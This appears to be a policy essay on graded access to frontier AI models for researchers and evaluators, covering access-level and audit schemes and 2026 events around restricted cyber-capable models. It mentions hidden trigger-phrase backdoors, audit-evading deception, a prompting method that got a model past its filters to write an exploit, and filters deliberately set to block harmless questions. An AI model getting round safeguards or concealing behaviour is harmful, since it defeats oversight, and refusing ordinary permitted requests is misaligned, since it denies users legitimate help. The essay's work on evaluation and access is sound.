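A patient who wants a diagnosis translated needs a working chatbot. A psychologist who studies that chatbot needs it to stay the same for months, and a laboratory that tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon needs a version that does not refuse. Supporters of graded access want the developer to give each of them only the access their purpose requires, through a channel the developer controls. They agree with advocates of openness that a chat window is not enough for serious research, but they don't think most outsiders need a copy of the model's weights. The difficulty is that, at present, the company whose model is under study usually decides what each purpose requires.

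### Lending a model without handing it over

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats a model as both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the file of weights, and on a suitable computer they can use it to draft an essay or sort social media posts. Anyone who downloads the file gets both. A company that keeps the file on its own machines can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as DNA synthesis laboratories keep their equipment and screen each order.

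Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. A developer that did not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Vetting is more precise because everyone else can still ask medical questions. The second set stops people from modifying or copying the model. Without it, someone could get around the use controls by retraining the model to drop its restrictions.

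A developer might instead publish most of a model and hold back the dangerous part. Shevlane argues that this rarely works, because the same practical knowledge can be used for good and harm. Microsoft researchers tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot they feared would give offensive answers, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People could not use the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute for that code, which then gave them the offensive answers too. Shevlane puts the staged release of GPT-2 in the same category, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news.

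Shevlane also described how outsiders might study a model without having a copy of it. A researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internal activity, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Many newer proposals for secure access are versions of this idea.

### From a gradient to a research interface

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places structured access on a six-step scale: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on a website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with data and code. A developer can also restrict the middle steps to approved people. Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable for downloads, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this.

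The scale shows what a developer has made available, which is different from what people can use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even in a compressed form. The chips alone cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices. A doctoral student could more easily run an experiment on a closed model through its API, even though that model is less open on the scale.

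For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and in 26 of those they studied only models that they or their employer had built. Academics wrote 18 papers and had that kind of access for one, mostly using open models instead. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which here means making models behave as users want, relied on an API. The sample began with the publications of five AI organisations, so it overstates how much of the field works inside companies, but the difference in access between company and academic researchers is large.

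In the interviews, seven researchers said that access often decided which projects they took on. Some had dropped a project because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the largest models. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. One published explanation of a model's odd behaviour depended on the assumption that the company had trained it on human feedback, but the author later learned that it had not. Researchers who test what models can do were less constrained because they could often work by sending prompts, though this was expensive for a university. Those who study the inner workings of models needed almost full access.

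Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API with five features beyond ordinary querying:

- information about the model's size, training data and later training
- the probabilities behind each output, and control over how the software draws from them
- versions that remain available after the company releases a newer model
- fine-tuning
- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers can isolate its effect

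The proposal left out access to the model's internal activity, on the grounds that in 2023 it was too sensitive to share for the sake of methods that were still immature. Researchers who had earned more trust would get access to more sensitive features, and a board independent of the company's own research would review each project.

### Three dimensions and three levels

Charnock and colleagues turned these ideas into a scheme for people who test models for dangerous abilities. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to work, and combine the three into levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

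| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, including to a helpful-only version and to copies from different points in training; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; choice of sampling method; the filters' verdicts | Full view and control of internal activity; training towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
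| Information | Topics included in and left out of the training data; standing instructions and tools; brief statements about internal tests; how safeguards work and perform | Detailed methods of the internal tests; settings and tool connections in the released product | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; data used for safety training; rules on staff access |
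| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it suits | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | A significant jump in ability | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice, which does not define the "appropriate" access it calls for. AL1 is more demanding than the label "black-box" suggests. A paying customer cannot switch off the filters or query a helpful-only version, and the outside testers who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got far less than the required 20 working days. A company could therefore give an evaluator advanced tools and still miss the lowest level by allowing too little time to use them.

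The dimensions also affect one another. Detailed documents are of little use to an evaluator who has only five days. Output probabilities can save time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples to get a reliable estimate. But more access in one dimension cannot fully make up for too little in another. For example, a developer may have trained a model, by accident or through sabotage, to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. An evaluator who can only send prompts may not find that phrase, even with a complete account of the model's design.

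Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and existing technical and legal protections can probably deal with any that remain. Frontier companies have also previously given outsiders fine-tuning, output probabilities and some control over sampling. But no company appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues also knew of no outside evaluator who had used white-box methods on a closed model, which makes AL3 largely untested. They worked from public documents, so companies may have allowed more in private.

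### How far an audit can be trusted

A tester with AL3 access to one model may still know little about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade how much confidence outsiders can place in an auditor's conclusions about the company, rather than the level of access. The table gives their four AI Assurance Levels, with their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
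|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system through an API for weeks or a few months, and reads a limited set of internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Spends months with grey-box access, internal records and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
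| AAL-3 | Monitors the company for years, with white-box access to all its models | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Checks hardware, records and sites continuously, using several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Auditing whole companies matters because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may test the flagship model thoroughly while staff use a riskier one inside the company. The company may relax a filter the week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may become part of an agent that splits the same task into steps that look harmless. An auditor also cannot judge how well a company guards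 its model weights from how well it defends its public API.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even the lowest would cover several university researchers for a year, so the scheme suits professional firms with clients or funders.

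The two sets of levels look similar, but they do not correspond. An AAL-1 auditor gets the scores used to compute a model's output probabilities, while Charnock and colleagues reserve those scores for AL2. A company that advertises "level 1 access" could therefore mean either AAL-1 or AL1.

### A study of medical advice

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot gives women with chest pain less urgent advice than it gives men. The researcher sends the same description of symptoms many times, changes only the patient's sex, and counts how often the chatbot recommends emergency care. If it does so for 90% of the men and 88% of the women, a standard statistical test needs about 3,800 answers for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 90% and 80%, the test would need about 200 for each sex.

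Model access for this study can be shallow. The researcher should test the public product with its filters and standing instructions in place, rather than a helpful-only version, because the public product is what patients use. But the researcher needs permission to send thousands of automated prompts, and a promise that the company will not change the model during the study. Access must also last far longer than 20 working days, since a journal's reviewers may ask for another experiment a year later. The study's needs therefore fall below AL1 on one dimension and beyond AL3 on another. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous abilities, and for other research the three dimensions are more useful than the levels themselves.

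Access to output probabilities would make the study cheaper. If the chatbot has to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the patient should go to hospital, a single query can show how likely each answer is, so the researcher doesn't have to collect and count thousands of answers. This works less well for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the model happened to generate for that query.

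If the gap is real, the researcher studying it next needs to find its source. It may come from the training data, from later training, or from a filter that treats some descriptions differently. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed often could not tell what a worrying answer meant because they lacked information about the training. The researcher studying the gap could ask the company to search its data for comparable cases, or to rerun the prompts on the model as it was before the later training. A first study with shallow access can thus justify a second with deeper access.

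### A test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose evaluators want to know, before a model's release, whether it could help someone with little training produce a dangerous pathogen. AL1 lets them test the helpful-only version with the filters off, because the public version's refusals would hide what the model knows. It also lets them read the model's reasoning, which can show whether a model that answers poorly lacks the knowledge or is deliberately withholding it.

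A poor result would still leave doubt, because some abilities emerge only after a little extra training. With AL2, the evaluators could fine-tune the model on biology examples and test it again. This matters most if the company plans to sell fine-tuning or publish the weights, since other people could then fine-tune the model too. The evaluators would also want to know which dual-use topics (those useful for both medicine and weapons) the training data covered, and how much of that material got through the company's data filters. Charnock and colleagues list an estimate of the amount that got through as information beyond what AL1 provides.

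To test the safeguards, which is a separate job, evaluators turn the filters back on, look for prompts that get through, and use the filters' outputs to see how close each attempt came. If the company will base its release decision on the results, there is a good case for giving the evaluators AL3 and more time.

This test is itself risky, because the evaluators have access to a model that answers anything, and their transcripts may contain instructions that nobody should publish. The company therefore has good reason to admit only a few people and to watch them closely. But the evaluators also need to keep their questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to do well on them.

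### What could go wrong at each level

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to match the level of protection to the level of danger in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their study for RUSI, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and on consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to the ways an intruder, a dishonest evaluator or a mistake could cause harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means that the access contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix follows, and a dash means that the study gives no rating.

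| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Internal activity and weights, to read | High | – | Medium | High |
| Internal activity and weights, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Results of internal tests | – | Low | Medium | High |
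| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ability to change a model has the highest risk rating of any kind of access, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. The biology test needs a limited form of this access for fine-tuning, while the medical study needs only the access in the first row. The full matrix also rates stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends, which are ordinary computer security problems that affect almost every kind of access.

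The ratings do not show how much risk an evaluator adds. Querying is rated "high" for the risk of getting past safeguards, but millions of customers can already try that, so an honest evaluator with a normal account adds almost no risk. An account with the filters switched off adds much more, even with the same rating. Risks with equal ratings can also differ in harm, since a leaked test report is usually less serious than stolen weights. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want evidence from real evaluations to replace expert judgement.

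In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approving the recipients offered little protection once they had the file. This leak is the best argument for keeping weights on the developer's servers even when the researchers are trustworthy.

The matrix covers risks to companies but leaves out risks to researchers. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* lists both, including copyright and breach-of-contract claims against researchers who test the systems. Hurel and colleagues do suggest a safe harbour for good-faith research among their contract terms. But the matrix also has no column for the harm that evaluators miss when they have too little access, so it will tend to favour caution about granting access.

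### How to let people in safely

Vetting is the simplest protection. A company checks who the evaluators are and, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, how well they secure their computers. A contract then forbids them to copy the model, requires them to destroy data afterwards, and sets a deadline for telling the company about any dangerous ability they find. OpenAI began such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer requests, but it covers only cybersecurity and is mainly meant to let defenders use a model in their work.

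The next level of access is remote queries that the company logs. Evaluators get an account limited to their task, a physical security key and a password that expires when the project ends. The company reviews the logs for suspicious patterns, such as someone systematically collecting answers to train a copy. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model and study its internal activity through an API.

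But detailed enough access to a model can reveal the model itself. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out the size and design of commercial models, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's internal activity could approximate its weights without much difficulty. A company that offers these tools has to limit how much each user can extract. Logging also creates a problem for evaluators, because it lets the company see their test questions. Brundage and colleagues want secure settings in which the company can neither watch the tests nor influence them.

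For confidential documents, evaluators can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices that it lends them. Companies negotiating a merger already do something similar. A "clean team" reads the other side's secrets in an isolated digital "clean room" and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit can also divide the material so that no one person sees all of it. These methods need no new technology and suit incident reports, decision records and samples of training data, but they are awkward for academics who teach in another country.

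A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the computer. It also lets the developer and the evaluator verify which program it is running. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test questions, both in encrypted form, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed on. For the biology test, this would keep the questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator.

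Two other tools address the same problem. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has proposed giving researchers a mock version of a system with fake data. They write and debug their analysis on the mock version, and the company then runs the finished code on the real system. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove mathematically that it had performed a stated calculation, such as a test on a particular model, without revealing the model. An outsider could then check the company's reported score without repeating the test.

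### Trials so far

OpenMined has tried secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, using its PySyft software. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trial protected both sides' secrets, but it used only small systems that were not in commercial service. This showed that the method works in principle. It has to become much more efficient for frontier models, because they run across many chips and evaluators may need millions of answers. Enclaves are also inconvenient for repeated testing, since everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

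Companies have gone further with ordinary methods. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of how they were built, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. Charnock and colleagues count this as AL2 access, and it involved the safeguards of real products. OpenAI also told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own tests. This took OpenAI almost no effort and gave METR a useful check, although METR had to take the company's word for it.

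The immaturity of the newer tools is therefore a good objection to AL3 but not to AL2. An API, a contract and a member of staff to answer questions are enough for a company to offer fine-tuning, output probabilities and a month of testing. Deep study of a model's internal activity is harder to arrange. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that such work needed full access to the code "in some complicated way" and could not yet be done through an API, though it might be in future. Another thought outsiders could map where a model stores certain facts without seeing the exact numbers. A third said, in effect, that any such map would reveal a lot about the model's design.

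### Who reaches the upper tiers

Graded access tends to favour people who already have access. Evaluators earn trust through earlier projects, so a newcomer with a good idea but no record would start in the lowest tier. Established organisations can also most easily provide the money and security that the upper tiers require. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone would have to settle hard questions about who belongs in each tier and what counts as research.

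The principle of least access also suits standard tests better than exploratory research. An evaluator running a standard test knows beforehand which tools it requires. Someone exploring a strange behaviour often does not, and may need to look at the model's internal activity to work out what question to ask. If researchers have to justify each tool in advance, the company will approve the predictable projects and turn down some of the most original ones. A sensible scheme would reserve some deep access for open-ended work by a few people, chosen for their competence rather than a detailed plan.

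A more serious worry is that a company will use vetting to keep out its critics. It can reject an applicant as a security risk without proving anything, and it can use confidentiality terms to stop those it admits from publishing their findings. Bucknall and Trager accept that access to the most sensitive information would come with limits on publication, and they leave researchers to decide whether to apply on those terms. Someone investigating bias in medical advice might reasonably refuse them. The worry is easy to answer for that study, because the access it needs is too shallow to justify vetting or secrecy. Both serve a real purpose in the biology test, which makes it much harder to tell whether a company is being cautious or protecting itself.

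Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers, and gave two replies. The first is that open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what anyone else does with it. People who want democratic control of AI should therefore want a body that sets the rules of access, and such rules can only work if the model stays behind an interface. The second is that wide availability does not necessarily help the less powerful, since employees cannot use an AI surveillance system on their boss even if they can freely download it.

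Both points are sound, but the first depends on a body that does not yet exist. Shevlane suggested that governments could require a minimum of access for outside researchers, or that an independent organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may do what with them. In 2024 Mozilla found that the EU's AI Act did not spell out minimum conditions for access and that British and American proposals were not binding. Two years later Hurel and colleagues still described decisions on access as ad hoc. Without a required minimum, limiting researchers to "the least access that the purpose requires" restricts what they may ask for without guaranteeing them any access.

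## The case for holding models back on security grounds

Supporters of restriction think the public should wait for some models, even if vetted researchers can work with them through a secure interface, because certain abilities help attackers immediately while defenders need time to prepare. They add that a company can widen access later but can't undo the harm from widening it too soon. Their argument is clearest in computer security, where finding a flaw in a program is the first step both to fixing it and to breaking in.

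### Why attackers gain first

An attacker who finds a flaw in hospital software can use it the same day, but a defender has to confirm it, report it to whoever maintains the software, wait for a patch and get every hospital to install it. A powerful model speeds up the search for both sides, but the later steps still depend on busy people. By June 2026, checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers also sometimes study a patch to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet. If everyone gets a strong model on the same day, attackers could do serious damage before defenders catch up, even if defenders gain more in the end.

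Giving defenders access to a model first lets them find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers have a similar one. This works only if the model is more capable than anything attackers already use, defenders use the time well, and nobody leaks the weights. The argument justifies only a temporary restriction.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the rules its filters follow, which restrict some security skills more than others. The filters block ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and similar work outright, because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. Writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) is part of a security professional's normal work, so Anthropic blocks it only until it can better control who has access. The filters should mostly allow people to look for flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic accepts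 the security profession's long-held view that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

The head-start argument fits biology less well. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, but Amodei argues that a defence against a new virus could take years, so a lead of a few months would achieve little. Anyone who agrees has reason to withhold dangerous biological abilities for much longer.

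Access is also hard to take back. Nobody can recall published weights. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but an attacker may already have saved a working exploit. Supporters conclude that companies should lean towards caution, since they can still release a model later if they have held it back for too long. That argument is persuasive when delay does little harm. But if a hospital's supplier has no access to the model and leaves a flaw unrepaired, the hospital may also suffer irreversible harm. Choosing who gets early access therefore matters as much as deciding to restrict it.

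### Restriction as a way to slow AI

Some people welcome restriction for a different reason. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's essay, for example, saw less public access as a step towards pausing AI development. Selling models helps pay for training the next ones, so a company that sells less may have to build more slowly. Patching every flaw would not give someone with this view a reason to release the model.

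This plan is weak because a ban on release does not stop training, and companies could, as Nardo pointed out, fund training in other ways. A company that serves fewer customers could also use its spare chips for research, and its staff could keep using the withheld model to build a better one. The public would see less of what AI can do and might be slower to demand a pause. Restricting access would probably slow AI development only if it cut revenue sharply or came with limits on training and internal use.

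### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic put the head-start argument into practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced that it did not plan to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

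Project Glasswing gave Mythos to defenders. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything as capable as Mythos more widely.

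On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose partners that met its security requirements and whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's announcement did not name the new partners, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them.

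Choosing partners by how widely their software is used makes sense when few can have access, because one repair to a popular program protects everyone who installs it. This approach does less for a small water company that runs its own software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and described access to models as a new source of competitive advantage for security firms. Selective access also benefits developers commercially, because they can charge for a model they consider too dangerous to sell openly. After the credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

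By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that they used their head start, but it doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, and it is harder to tell whether the head start prevented attacks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

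### A preview for the US government

The government was already involved in decisions about who got access to Mythos. In late April or early May, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials opposed a wider release because Anthropic lacked computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied the shortage and said talks about adding partners were continuing.

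On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the examination, and that the White House had postponed a signing in May over worries about American competitiveness.

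The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the slower work of distributing patches. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the restricted models where appropriate. A company that chooses partners by their reach might pass over such organisations.

The order does not authorise requiring a licence or permission to release a model. Ten days later, the government stopped one by other means.

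### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. A week earlier it had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. The two announcements are compatible because Fable 5's filters withheld those abilities from the public. The filters sent suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic deliberately set them to catch many harmless requests too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch on the second day. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with AI research, a restriction that had commercial motives as well. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 performed about as well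 as Opus 4.8 in tests of hacking skill, and that Mythos 5 performed far better.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone that day, but complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had led to the letter. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its filters, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

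*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company later repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is correct, the suspension kept very little from attackers. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were supposed to have a head start. Officials may have had better reasons than they gave. Nobody knows at first how serious a reported hole in a powerful model's safeguards is, so a pause of a few days to find out is easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks.

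The government never published its order or the legal basis for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but they had never issued one this broad. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it was also the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

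Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

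Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary programming more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and quick reports of serious holes in its safeguards. In return the government lifted its controls, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

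OpenAI faced similar pressure that month and, at the government's request, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before a wider release in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The executive order had described government previews as voluntary, but after 12 June developers knew what the government could do if they refused.

### How security researchers get access

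Both companies now relax their safeguards for vetted security researchers. By May, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels, which the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with examples. When asked to write an exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for the flaw. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live system. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, did attack a live system. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, rather than to be better at hacking, and offered it to a smaller group who test critical systems with permission. The programme still blocks password theft, spreading malware and attacks on other people's systems.

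Anthropic expanded its own programme on 6 October. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences; writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
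| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier includes the newer Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can now apply for a model more capable than the one about 50 organisations had in April. The checks are stricter for offensive work. For example, a small testing firm without the usual industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse, and it reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

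These programmes largely address the complaint that filters obstruct legitimate security work. They are less useful to people who study the models themselves, because the tiers change which requests the safeguards block but do not let researchers see a model's internal activity or training.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the model's results without direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because an attacker can steer the model towards harmful work. A list of flaws could still help someone who scanned another organisation's code, so the company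 has to monitor what people submit. But this approach can reach many more defenders than a programme that vets each one, and it suits small organisations with no security experts to question a model.

### RUSI's criticism

Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI in June, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different people different levels of access, but she objects to how companies and the US government decide. She asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. She argues that as governments treat access as a matter of national security, a few people settle these questions with little public debate.

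Hurel's first concern is fragmentation. Each company designs its own access levels, and some security researchers cannot tell what kind of access they have received or how far they may go in testing a model. The government has added a classified threshold. Hurel contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to models but does so under a published law. Independent evaluators suffer most from the confusion, since nobody has agreed how much access they need.

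Exclusion affects everyone outside the United States, including allies, who learned from the June order that they could lose a leading model overnight. Hurel expects such restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If she is right, a policy meant to keep powerful AI from hostile actors could spread models that Washington does not control.

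She uses "capture" to mean that the government could shape what companies sell, which is almost the reverse of the regulatory capture David Sacks warned of. Without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate with Washington alone. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it would not let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Other companies may not want to refuse, since close ties to the government can bring them contracts.

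Anthropic's October rules meet part of this criticism. Applicants can read what each tier allows and what evidence they need, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic also decides the new applications, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A foreign electricity company that wants the top tier must also pass a review in which the US government takes part, and the government's criteria are unpublished.

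### Is early control worth its flaws?

Supporters of restriction can reply that good rules take years to write, while each new model brings new abilities. If Anthropic had waited in April for governments and companies to agree on a standard, it would have had to either release Mythos Preview to everyone or keep it from the defenders as well. Anthropic estimated that rivals might match the model as early as December. Rules would be much less effective if they came after several companies had released such models, or after one had published the weights.

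Relaxing an early restriction is also easier than imposing a late one. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, then opened applications to individuals in October. Nobody lost anything at any of these steps. By contrast, tightening access in June interrupted the work of people around the world without warning.

This reply is convincing about timing but is a weaker defence of secrecy, because publishing the reasons for a decision takes far less time than agreeing on an international standard. The June directive came early enough, three days after Fable 5's release. Its main faults were its breadth and the lack of any explanation, and different timing would not have fixed them. There is also a risk that temporary powers will last, because a government that can stop a model with a private letter has little incentive to replace that power with a law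 that courts and companies can use against it.

Hurel's proposal allows for the need to move quickly. Companies and governments would first agree on a common vocabulary and publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show. Formal standards would come later. She thinks governments could share the general procedure for a test even when its details have to stay classified.

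## The commercial case against wider access

A company may want to keep a model closed even if nobody could use it to do harm. It has spent billions of dollars on research, chips and salaries, and it has to earn that money back before rivals offer the same thing for less. Companies make this argument less openly than the security argument, so some critics suspect that they use safety as a cover for it. The commercial argument is easier to judge separately from safety, and parts of it are strong.

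### What a company could lose

Much of what makes one model better than another is knowledge that competitors could use immediately, such as which data helped, how to keep thousands of chips working together and which promising ideas failed. Companies get this knowledge from expensive experiments. If a company had to share its results, competitors could skip the experiments and charge less, and investors would have less reason to fund more experiments. Courts also generally protect a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that casually shows its methods to one outsider may find it harder to stop others from using them.

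Frontier developers guard this knowledge closely. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and text generated by other models.

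Computing costs depend on the study. Comparing a chatbot's advice to men and women with chest pain, as in the earlier example, takes about 7,600 answers. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert gives Fable 5's launch price as $50 per million output tokens in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. At that price, all the answers would cost about $190 if each were 500 tokens long. Studying a model's internal activity costs far more. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer produces a million numbers for every token it reads. At two bytes per number, the record for a million tokens fills two terabytes. The researcher also needs time on the developer's chips.

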